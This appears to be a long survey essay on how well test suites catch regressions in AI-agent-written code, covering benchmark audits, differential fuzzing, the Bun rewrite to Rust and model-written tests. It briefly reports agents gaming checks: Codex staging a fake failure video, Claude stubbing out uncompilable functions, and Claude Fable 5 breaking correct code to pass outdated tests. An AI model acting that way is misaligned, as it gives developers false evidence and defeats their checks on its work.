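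Most of these failures weren't regressions. The developers had often fixed a bug without adding a test for it, so a patch that did nothing could also pass, and GPT-4o returned the code unchanged 15 times. It deleted unrelated code nine times. One of those deletions removed three special cases from a parser generator, and the tests caught it. The study therefore shows that an old test suite is a weak check on whether a bug is fixed, but it shows little about how well the suite protects existing behaviour.

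In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three agent systems. The benchmark grades a patch by running only the test files that the developers edited along with their own fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran each project's other test files, they found regressions in 68 patches (7.8%), each of which failed a test that the developers' fix passed.

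Wang and colleagues then looked for faults that the developers' tests missed. They had a language model write tests meant to give different results on the agent's patch and the developers' patch, which is a form of differential testing. The results differed for 29.6% of the agent's patches. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the task descriptions didn't specify what the program should do.

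Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 completed the task but broke something else. One was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. When creating a point, the library wrongly treated ordinary coordinates as imaginary numbers and rejected them, but only if a setting called `evaluate` was off. The developers corrected how the library recognised imaginary numbers. The agent instead made the library skip the check whenever `evaluate` was off, so it accepted ordinary coordinates again but also accepted imaginary ones. No developer test tried imaginary coordinates with `evaluate` off.

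Agents also tended to change too much. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change the developers hadn't made, and in only 4 it came from something the agent had left out. Faulty extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. The new return value for a blank price in `parse_price` is this kind of mistake.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the 877 passing patches, or about 97, were wrong. Running every developer test exposed 68 of them, which suggests that the full test suite catches about 70% of wrong patches. This figure is rough and probably too high, because some of the 51 undecided patches may also be wrong and the generated tests can't have found every difference. It also applies only to patches that had already passed the most relevant test files.

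Later work with stronger tests found more faults. Yu and colleagues ran their new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the same benchmark and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches handled a database password correctly when it was text but failed when it was a number, and the original test covered only text.

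Yu and colleagues checked the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were faulty because they required details specific to the developers' solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. When they exclude those 53 tasks, they still reject 1,683 patches, or 15%. These figures include many incomplete fixes as well as regressions, and they leave out working patches that a project's maintainers would still turn down.

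Harder benchmarks have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had earlier recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are defective. Human reviewers judged the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks to be tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. Other tasks had tests so strict that they rejected correct work. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

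### Flaky tests

A test can also fail when the code has no fault. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Its result may depend on the speed of the machine, a network connection or the order in which the tests run. Other tests fail only on some machines. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* mentions tests in the original SWE-bench that could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or version of Python.

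Rare random failures add up quickly in a large test suite. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, at least one will fail on a sound change 63% of the time. Rejecting sound changes because of these failures slightly raises the share of broken changes among those that pass. In the earlier example, rejecting a fifth of the sound changes would raise that share from 1.3% to 1.6%.

The greater danger is that people get used to rerunning a failed test until it passes. Some regressions also appear only now and then, for example when two parts of a program happen to write to the same file at once. If such a regression makes a test fail half the time, a developer who allows three attempts will see it pass seven times out of eight.

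Researchers face the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues ran each generated test 20 times on each patch and kept it only if it passed every time on one patch and failed at least once on the other. This removes tests that often fail at random, but not all of those that rarely do. A test with a 5% chance of failing at random on each run, on either patch, still has a 46% chance of being kept. Some of the differences behind the 29.6% may therefore be spurious. The finding that 22 patches were wrong is more certain because the researchers read the code.

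### Behaviour that tests rarely check

Some behaviour is hard to write an assertion for. A test that requires the web shop's import to finish within two seconds will fail whenever the machine is busy, but with a ten-second limit it will miss a change that makes the import three times slower. Testing appearance poses a similar problem. A screenshot comparison will fail over a slightly different font, and a more tolerant one may miss a button that has moved behind a picture.

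These gaps matter more when agents write the code, because agents make so many changes. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, an essay by an engineer who uses agents heavily, warns that when agents ship the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything without a safeguard against getting worse will get worse quickly. The engineer adds that two programs can pass the same strict correctness test and still differ in quality. The engineer also once asked Codex to find which change had broken part of an untested user interface. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before a certain change and failing after it, but it had staged the failure in an artificial browser setup.

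Users also rely on behaviour that nobody promised. Suppose the web shop has always listed rows held for review in the order they arrived, and an employee has a spreadsheet that depends on that order. The order isn't covered by any specification or test, so an agent may sort the list by name and break the spreadsheet while every test passes.

Adding an assertion for every such behavior would make the program very hard to change. Some of the tests that Yu and colleagues loosened required the exact wording of an error message. Loosening them was reasonable for a benchmark, because a correct solution may word its errors differently. But if another company's software searches for the old wording, changing it is a regression.

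## Refactorings and rewrites: comparing the new program with the old

A refactoring reorganises existing code, for instance by splitting one long function into three. A rewrite, or port, replaces a program with a new one, often in another programming language. Neither should change what the program does, so nobody has to list the behaviour to preserve. To find out how the new version should handle a blank price, for example, a developer can run the old version on one.

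The old program serves as the oracle. If the refactored program behaves differently, the refactoring contains a mistake, unless the old behaviour was a bug. By contrast, Wang and colleagues often could not tell which of two patches was right.

### Running both versions on the same inputs

Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing the results. In differential fuzzing, a tool called a fuzzer generates the inputs, usually thousands of them. Nobody has to write an expected result for each input.

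For `parse_price`, the comparison takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def outcome(function, text):
    try:
        return repr(function(text))
    except Exception as error:
        return type(error).__name__

for text in inputs:
    before = outcome(old_parse_price, text)
    after = outcome(new_parse_price, text)
    if before != after:
        print(repr(text), before, after)
```

The fuzzer first fills `inputs` with short random strings of digits, letters, spaces, dots and dollar signs. The loop then runs both versions on each string. `outcome` turns the result into text, or records the type of error if the function stops with one, since errors should stay the same too. Both versions turn the string "nan" into a special value meaning "not a number", which in Python does not equal itself, so comparing the results directly instead of as text would report a difference where there is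 none.

Here are five of the strings a fuzzer might try:

| Input | Old version | New version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"12"` | 12.0 | 12.0 | No difference |
| `"abc"` | ValueError | ValueError | No difference |
| `"$4.50"` | ValueError | 4.5 | The change the developer requested |
| `"$"` | ValueError | 0.0 | A case nobody specified |
| `""` | None | 0.0 | The regression |

The last step is to shrink each mismatch by removing parts of the input for as long as the two versions still disagree. A tool that deletes the last character each time would shrink "$4.50" to "$4.5", then "$4.", and eventually to the empty string, where it would happen to find the regression. But shrinking can just as easily lead from a real fault to a harmless difference, so it is safer to shrink each kind of mismatch separately. Shrinking is more useful with large inputs. If the team compared whole stock lists,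 a mismatch in a 500-row file would shrink to a single row with a blank price.

The `parse_price` change was not a refactoring, because the developer wanted new behaviour for dollar signs. The team can still compare the old and new versions by leaving out strings that begin with a dollar sign. The two versions should agree on all other strings, and they do, except on the empty string.

### What the comparison needs

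The inputs used to compare the two versions have to be ones the program is meant to handle. Two correct versions of a function that searches a sorted list may give different answers on an unsorted one, and that difference isn't a regression. The inputs also have to include those that would expose a fault. If the new version fails only on the empty string, a fuzzer that picks a random length from 0 to 8 characters will try it about once in nine attempts, but one that always produces at least one character will never find the fault.

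Rarer faults take more inputs to find. If a share *p* of the generated inputs exposes a fault, the chance that *n* inputs find it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a fault shows up on one input in 10,000, a run of 2,000 inputs has an 18% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. Many fuzzers improve the odds by recording which lines each input runs and building later inputs from those that reached a new line. Agreement on every generated input is strong evidence that two versions are equivalent, but covering every possible input requires a machine-checked proof.

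Side effects also make the two versions difficult to compare, because `import_row` returns nothing and instead puts a product on sale or holds it for review. Running both versions on the live shop would publish each product twice. The team could instead replace `publish` and `hold_for_review` with stand-ins that only record how the program called them, and compare the two records. For a blank price, the old version's record would contain a row held for review, and the new version's a row published at 0.0.

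Programs that depend on chance or timing can give different results from run to run, as flaky tests do. Developers can run both versions with the same random seed and a fixed clock time. They can also run the old version more than once to see how much its results vary before comparing it with the new one.

Some differences don't appear in the output. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Java library, where a function returned a fresh list of words. A developer shortened the function so that it returned a fixed-size view of the library's internal data. Both lists hold the same words, so comparing their contents finds no difference, but a program that tries to add a word to the fixed-size one crashes.

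A refactoring can also prevent the same test from running on both versions. If it renames a function, a test that calls the old name no longer compiles. To avoid this, Ayub and colleagues propose having a language model write a small class that uses only functions present in both versions, and then write tests for that class. A commit (a saved change) counts as behaviour-changing if any test gives different results before and after it.

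They tried it with GPT-5 on 183 commits by human developers from seven Java projects. Three of them had labelled the commits by hand. It found 53 of the 95 commits that changed behaviour (56%) and raised no false alarms on the rest. Almost all of those detections needed the newly written class. Tests that went through the projects' own code exposed only about 15% of them, partly because libraries often contain functions that nothing else in the library calls. In one case, reaching the changed function through existing code would have required a connection to a real mail server.

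### How often refactorings change behaviour

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) used this kind of comparison to check both the models and the tests. Six models refactored 364 short Python programs from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three collections of programming exercises that come with tests. Each model refactored each program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, which gave 4,368 refactorings. The models were told to return a program unchanged if they could not safely improve it.

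A fuzzer then generated 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each of the longer programs in APPS. GPT-4 had worked out which inputs were valid, and people had checked its work. A refactoring counted as not equivalent if even one output differed. Dristi and Dwyer discarded refactorings that ran out of time or did not compile, and analysed the remaining 3,538.

| Model | Refactorings that changed behaviour |
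|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.0% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| Codestral | 35.1% |

In all, 933 refactorings changed behaviour. The share that did so was 22% on HumanEval and 32% on APPS, whose programs are more complex. It was about 26% both for refactorings meant to simplify a program and for those meant to speed it up.

Dristi and Dwyer ran the exercises' own tests on the 933 faulty refactorings, and 202 passed every test. The existing tests therefore caught about 78% of the behaviour changes that fuzzing found, a detection rate that the benchmarks of agents could not provide. APPS has about 21 tests per exercise and MBPP has only three, but they missed nearly the same share, so having more tests did not help. If every equivalent refactoring passed its tests, about 7% of the refactorings that passed had changed behaviour.

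The 78% could be too low or too high. Tests would probably have caught many of the 830 discarded refactorings, and if all 830 were broken and failed the tests, the rate would be 89%. But the fuzzer must have missed some changes that the tests missed too, and counting those would lower the rate.

The rates for the models are weak evidence about today's agents, because most of the six models were already old in February 2026, they had to answer without running anything, and the programs were tiny compared with a real project. The figure for the tests depends less on the age of the models, although a better model probably makes subtler mistakes, which the same tests would catch less often.

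Newer agents have attempted much larger refactorings. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 refactorings that developers had carried out in 87 open-source projects, in six programming languages. On average, each refactoring changed 91.5 files and about 2,600 lines. Agents received a detailed description of each refactoring and could run the project's tests as they worked. The researchers then ran the test suite, which had 1,639 tests on average. GPT-5.2 kept the suite passing in 76% of the tasks, compared with 49% for MiniMax M2.7, 47% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30% for the small Qwen3 Coder.

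This was partly due to budget limits. Each attempt had a budget of $11, and GPT-5.2 ran out in 14 tasks, so some of its failures may be unfinished work. The agents' editing methods also mattered. GPT-5.2 made separate, targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project, which are cheaper but also change text that only looks like the target. Sonnet 4.5 actually ran the tests more often than GPT-5.2 did.

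These figures cover only breakage that the tests detected, and the criterion was lenient. Thillen and colleagues ran the test suite five times on the original code and five times on the developers' refactored version, and required the agent's results to be no worse than the worst results from those runs. They counted passes and failures without checking which tests had failed, so an agent that broke one test and repaired another could still meet the criterion.

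Passing tests also don't show that a refactoring has happened, because code that an agent leaves unchanged passes as it did before. Thillen and colleagues therefore added an average of 81 static-analysis rules per task, which check for code patterns that the refactoring should remove or introduce. When they gave GPT-5.2 only a vague hint of what to improve, it kept the tests passing more often, in 87% of tasks, but edited about a third as many lines and satisfied only 11% of the rules.

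### Asking a model to judge

A team that can't run both versions might ask a language model to read them and say whether the behaviour has changed. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, tested this on 226 bugs in the refactoring commands of three Java editors, Eclipse, NetBeans and IntelliJ IDEA. These commands follow fixed rules, but they make some of the same mistakes as language models.

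In one case, a program printed the first item of a list only if a condition was true. IntelliJ moved this code into a new function and passed the first item to it as an argument. Java works out a function's arguments before calling it, so the program now fetched the first item whether or not the condition was true, and crashed when the list was empty. The new code compiles, and any test with a non-empty list would pass. IntelliJ's developers did not understand the first report of the bug.

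GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of the 226 faulty refactorings, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, recognised 80.5%. But 185 of the refactored programs did not compile, so a compiler would have caught those faults without a model's help. The other 41 changed the program's behaviour. GPT-5.4 missed about 14 bugs, and if all of those were among the 41, it recognised only about two thirds of the bugs that a compiler would not catch. The programs were also only 3 to 28 lines long, and because every refactoring was faulty, the scores don't measure false alarms.

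Ayub and colleagues did measure false alarms, by asking three models to judge whether each of their 183 real commits changed behaviour, without running any code. The models found between 77% and 92% of the behaviour changes, while running generated tests had found 56%. However, between 16% and 19% of the commits the models flagged had not changed behaviour. A model can point to a suspicious change, and a test that gives different results on the two versions can then confirm that the behaviour differs.

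### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, a single engineer, Jarred Sumner, used agents to rewrite Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript code outside the browser, installs packages and bundles code for websites. People download Bun over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust. Sumner wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had kept crashing Bun. He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so this is an insider's account, though an unusually specific one.

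Two decisions made the old program useful as an oracle. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the old structure and changed as little behaviour as possible, and left improvements for later. Bun's test suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, and tested Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests and checked about 1.39 million assertions per run.

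Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others, which had not seen its reasoning, looked for faults. In one case, the new code handed a data channel to a library to close later, but Rust freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would later have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code still compiled, and tests might well have missed the error because the effects of such errors often depend on timing.

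In the first full run of the test suite on the new version, 972 of about 4,170 test files failed. Agents worked through the failures, and two days later 23 files were still failing. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to get there. He also checked by hand that the tests were really running. This was sensible, because earlier, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude had replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders.

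At least one of the failures resulted from an improvement. An old test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 nested levels and expected an error, because the Zig version could not read that many. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file without an error, so the test failed.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions that had got into the new version, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He explains four of them:

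- **A vanishing line.** Zig always runs the code inside an `assert`. Rust removes a `debug_assert!` from the version that users download, along with any work done inside it. One of these lines also registered a file for live updates, so live updates broke for some projects. The version that developers use for debugging worked.
- **An odd byte.** One text format uses two bytes per unit. When a file had an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last one and the new version crashed.
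- **A stand-in number.** An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. It also exposed an old mistake in the Zig code, which had been able to write past the end of a list unnoticed. Rust stopped the program instead.
- **A stray letter.** The new version inserted text into a message before it processed the message's colour codes, where the old one had done this afterwards. As a result, one command printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

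Fuzzing both versions would probably have found the odd byte, since about half of all random files in that format have an odd length. It could have found the vanishing line only if the team had compared the builds that users receive. The stand-in number mattered only in projects with hundreds of thousands of file names, which few fuzzers would generate. A text search would have found it, though, because it was labeled as a stand-in in a code comment. After the merge, Bun's team began fuzzing all of its parsers, the parts that read code and data files, which has led to about 15 fixes. But fuzzing a single version is normally used to find crashes and would not detect an extra "r".

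Nineteen regressions amount to one for every 28,000 lines of the old program, which seems low for a change that no human read in full. The count may have grown since, because Bun had not yet made its first regular release in Rust, although Claude Code had been running on the new version since June. The count also doesn't give a detection rate for the test suite, because many of the 972 failing files must have failed due to unfinished work, and nobody knows how many separate faults caused the failures. Sumner also counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes, including one that wasted about 3 megabytes of memory every time Bun bundled a certain project. A strict comparison with the old version would have reported many of those fixes as differences.

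GitHub replaced the software behind its coding agent one piece at a time. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the new version has 800,000 lines of Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the move from TypeScript took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. An interface between the two languages let old and new parts run together. Sumner had rejected this gradual approach for Bun because it requires temporary code that developers must later remove. Its advantage is that when something breaks, developers can search one recent piece instead of the whole program.

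Both companies had tests before they started. The web application that Smolić and colleagues refactored had almost none, so they first had models write 382 tests that recorded what its roughly 19,000 lines of code already did. The models then reorganised the code and were not allowed to edit the tests, except in rare cases such as a renamed variable. The team can keep checking the new code against the recorded results after the old program is gone. But the tests cover only the inputs that the models chose, and they require the new code to reproduce any wrong answers recorded from the old program.

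## Tests written by the agent itself

The models that refactored the web application wrote their tests first, based on a program already in use. A coding agent often changes the program first, then writes tests for the new version and puts both into the same pull request.

*An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that five agents had opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Part of the rise came from a change in the mix of agents. All the January pull requests came from Devin, whose rate stayed at about a third, while most of the July ones came from OpenAI's Codex. But Codex's own rate also rose, from 31% in May to 58% in July. These figures are more than a year old, and they don't measure whether the tests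 check anything.

### One misreading in two places

Suppose the agent that changed `parse_price` also tidied up its tests. It notices that `test_empty_price` has no assertion, deletes it, and adds these two:

```python
def test_dollar_sign():
    assert parse_price("$4.50") == 4.5

def test_blank_price():
    assert parse_price("") == 0.0
```

Both tests pass, and the test suite looks better than before because the test for a blank price now has an assertion. But that assertion passes only if the function returns the wrong value. If a developer later corrects the function to return `None` again, `test_blank_price` will fail.

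An agent could have written this test in two ways. It may have decided that a function for reading prices should always return a number, and written both the code and the test from that belief. Or it may have called the function without deciding what it should return, seen 0.0, and copied that value into the assertion. In both cases the oracle isn't independent of the code, so the test can't show whether 0.0 is correct.

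In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models solve short Python exercises and kept wrong solutions that still passed at least half of the exercise's own tests. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote from the exercise description before any code. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not remove this difference.

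Both rates are low partly because, for each exercise, the researchers chose the wrong solution that was hardest to detect. The models were also fairly small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Still, hiding the code solved only part of the problem, since the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults.

### Fault-enforcing tests in three Python libraries

`test_blank_price` is a fault-enforcing test, one that passes on faulty code and fails once someone fixes the fault. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured how often a model writes such tests for real projects. They used 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, large libraries for scientific computing, quantum computing and data analysis. They planted 60,780 small faults, one at a time, in and around the functions those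 pull requests had changed.

The researchers first ran each project's own tests, which detected 58.6% of the testable mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. Some of the undetected mutants must have been equivalent to the original code, so a model then had up to eight attempts to write a test that distinguished each one from the correct version. It succeeded for about 41% of the undetected mutants in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. If all the others were equivalent, the projects' tests caught 78%, 74% and 21% of the mutants that changed the code's behavior. These tests would probably do better on an average change, because the researchers chose pull requests in which the existing tests did not run every changed line.

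The study then used the faults that the developers' tests had missed but the model could detect, because a team would probably merge a pull request containing one. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as a developer's assistant and wrote a test for each faulty version. It saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the diff between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed.

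Tools of this kind normally throw away a test that still fails at the end. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests too, and ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code. The table below shows the four possible outcomes, with an example of each for `parse_price`. The last column gives the lowest and highest share among the three projects.

| Kind of test | Faulty code | Correct code | Example | Share of tests |
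|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | `parse_price("") is None` | 2.4–4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | `parse_price("") == 0.0` | 8.4–16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | `parse_price("12") == 12.0` | 41.4–69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | `parse_price("abc") == 0.0` | 15.9–37.0% |

Tests that enforced a fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed one. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, the model wrote at least one test that enforced a planted fault.

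Keeping only the tests that pass makes this worse, because a test that reveals a fault has to fail on the faulty code and is therefore discarded. Of the tests that a tool with this rule would have kept, 11% to 29% enforced the fault, depending on the project, and the rest were weak.

Some tests enforced behaviour odd enough that a careful reader might have noticed it. In one SciPy pull request, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings failed with an error, and the generated test required that error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones.

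These percentages apply only to code that already contains a fault the project's tests have missed. If 2% of an agent's changes contained such a fault, and the agent wrote the same number of tests for each change, at most about 0.3% of its tests would enforce faulty behavior. Though few, these tests would protect mistakes that nothing else in the project has caught.

### What happens to these tests later

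Charoosaei and colleagues then followed the fault-enforcing tests through each project's history. After each of up to 49 later pull requests, they put the same fault back into the new version of the code and reran the test. At the end, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still enforced their fault. Almost all the rest had dropped out because a developer had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven of the 2,480 tests began to detect the fault, all because code around it had changed and now crashed.

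As the projects grew, the developers' own tests failed on the planted fault at some point in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases. The researchers also simulated projects that had merged many faults, up to 24 at once. At the end, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a working test that enforced them.

This persistence is partly due to the method. An unchanged test and an unchanged fault will keep giving the same result unless the code near them changes, and in the simulation no user complained and no developer read a strange assertion and deleted it. The result shows that ordinary work on a project rarely removes such tests by accident, but not how long a real team would keep them. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) lists how often projects remove, rewrite or disable agent-written tests as an open question.

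The study also used artificial bugs, made by simple swaps such as a minus for a plus, and some were too obvious to be realistic. It tested only one small model. A stronger model might notice more bugs, but Charoosaei and colleagues suspect it might also be better at following the instruction to write a passing test.

The wrong test does harm when someone tries to fix the fault. In the web shop, a developer who restores `None` sees `test_blank_price` fail and has to work out whether the test or the fix is wrong. An agent making the same fix may trust the test and put 0.0 back. Wrong expectations in an agent's own tests can redirect a repair in this way, according to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026). Outdated tests had the same effect in the lkml library, where Claude Fable 5 broke correct code to make them pass.

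### Writing the tests again after every change

A team could avoid old mistakes in its tests by having a model write a new suite for each version of the program. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) studied this approach in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*. They had eight models write tests for short Java and Python programs and kept only the programs for which every test passed. They then edited each program and had the same model, in a new session, write a suite for the edited version without seeing the old one.

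Some edits changed what the program did, for example by making a loop stop one step early. After these edits, the models wrote an average of 9.7 tests with no counterpart in the old suite and left out 8.8 that had been there. Haroon and colleagues counted two tests as the same if they ran the same lines, and they call the sum of added and omitted tests, here 18.5, test churn. Other edits changed only the appearance of the code, for example by renaming a variable or adding an `else` branch that did nothing. No test needed to change after these edits, but churn was higher, at 22.7 tests.

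The new suites were also worse. After edits that didn't change the program's behaviour, only 79% of the new tests passed, and the share of branches (alternative paths through the code) that they ran fell from 76% to 69%. Part of this drop may be due to chance. A model seldom writes the same suite twice, and the study included only programs for which the model's first suite was perfect, so the second was likely to be worse even if the code hadn't changed.

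Churn matters because a test can catch a regression only if the test is still in the project. Suppose the web shop's suite once had the correct assertion for blank prices. An agent that rewrites the whole suite after its change may leave that assertion out, or rewrite it to expect 0.0. No test then fails, and the old rule is visible only as a deleted line in the pull request.

Another result seems to contradict the SciPy study. Of the 23,977 new tests that failed after edits that changed behaviour, 99% passed on the original program. The models were given only the edited code, yet these tests checked for the original behaviour. Haroon and colleagues treat this as a weakness because the edits in their scenario were deliberate, but the same tests would have revealed a mistaken edit.

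The difference is probably due to the programs, which were short solutions to programming exercises. A model can often guess what such a program is for even when one line is wrong, but the right behaviour of a function deep inside SciPy is much harder to guess. The procedures also differed. Haroon and colleagues let models repair tests that did not compile but kept tests with failing assertions, which a tool that requires tests to pass would have repaired or discarded.

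### How much the tests check

Even when every expected value is right, the tests may check too little. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write complete test suites for 165 command-line programs. The agents received a detailed specification of each program but did not see its code, so they could not copy faults from the code. The researchers ran each suite on the correct program and on an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke one requirement.

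| Agent's model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

The best agent's tests were nearly all correct, but they missed almost half the mutants. The agents understood the specifications well enough to write the programs themselves, and the programs Opus 5 wrote passed 92% of the benchmark's reference tests. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program while it wrote its tests made more of the tests valid but raised the share of mutants detected by only 0.4 percentage points.

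The agents mostly tested the main features and left out combinations and unusual cases. The specification for ast-grep, a code-search tool, lets users search several files at once, but one mutant ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught this, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with one. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell. One of Opus 5's tests requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

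Detection rates for ordinary regressions could be higher or lower than these scores. Egashira and colleagues built the mutants to be narrow, and for 73% of them exactly one reference test failed, out of a typical suite of 679. A regression that breaks several things at once is easier to catch. But few real projects have a specification as complete as the benchmark's. On 30 programs with extensive developer documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol detected 25.5% of mutants from the benchmark's specification and 4.0% from the documentation.

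Using a higher reasoning setting helps somewhat. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31% at its lowest setting and 47% at a very high one, which cost about five times as much.

Telling an agent which testing technique to use may not help. In September 2026 an engineer published a trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program for the compression format Zstandard from scratch, under 26 prompts. Some prompts named a technique, such as fuzzing or mutation testing, and others named a testing library. The engineer ran each prompt 160 times and graded the programs with hidden tests. No prompt produced much better results than the others, and agents with no instructions about testing did better than average.

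The agents mostly wrote their usual tests and applied the requested technique to parts of the program that were unlikely to be wrong. For example, they often got the order of some reversed data wrong, then tested it with data that read the same in both directions. Agents that were supposed to compare two independent versions wrote the same mistake into both. Those that fuzzed usually sent random bytes, which the program rejected at once. The agent generated random inputs with a sensible structure in only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs, and about half of those 10 found real bugs.

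The trial concerned new programs, which have no earlier version to serve as an oracle, so it is weaker evidence about regressions.

### When the agent's own tests pass

In BOBA-Bench, which gives agents chains of 20 requests and checks their work with hidden tests, submissions that followed a passing test run by the agent failed almost as often as the rest. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing run. Since 59% of the failed submissions followed a passing run, these figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions that didn't. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents test what they wrote instead of what the request asked for.

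An agent's own tests can still be useful while it works, because it usually edits its code before submitting if it sees a test fail. It may have fixed many mistakes this way that nobody counted. But once the agent has finished, a developer learns almost nothing from hearing that its tests passed.

In an earlier experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of these suites passed on the developers' correct code. This is a stricter measure than the 96% of valid tests in TestSuiteBench, because a single wrong test makes a whole suite fail. If 4% of tests are wrong and the mistakes are independent, a suite of 20 tests has only a 44% chance of containing no wrong tests.

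A second model could review the finished work instead. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each of the ten models then reviewed every implementation without being told which model had written it, and could write and run tests. On average, their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

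As reviewers, the Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, rejected about 23% of the wrong implementations and 8% of the correct ones. If 86 of 1,000 submissions were wrong, as in the chains, it would reject about 71 correct submissions and 20 wrong ones, and accept the other 66 wrong ones.

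The test was hard because each wrong implementation came from an agent that had already failed to catch the error. The models that judged whether Ayub and colleagues' commits had changed behaviour did far better, probably because a reviewer can answer that question without knowing what the program should do.

### Safeguards and their limits

A common rule for bug fixes is that the new test must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. This guarantees that the test detects the bug. The rule would exclude `test_empty_price`, which has no assertions and passes on both versions.

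The rule does not prevent fault-enforcing tests. `test_blank_price` meets it because the test fails on the old function, which returned `None`, and passes on the new one. Charoosaei and colleagues ran their fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request and found the enforced behaviour in only 0.2% of the cases they could compare, so nearly all the tests in those cases would also have met the rule.

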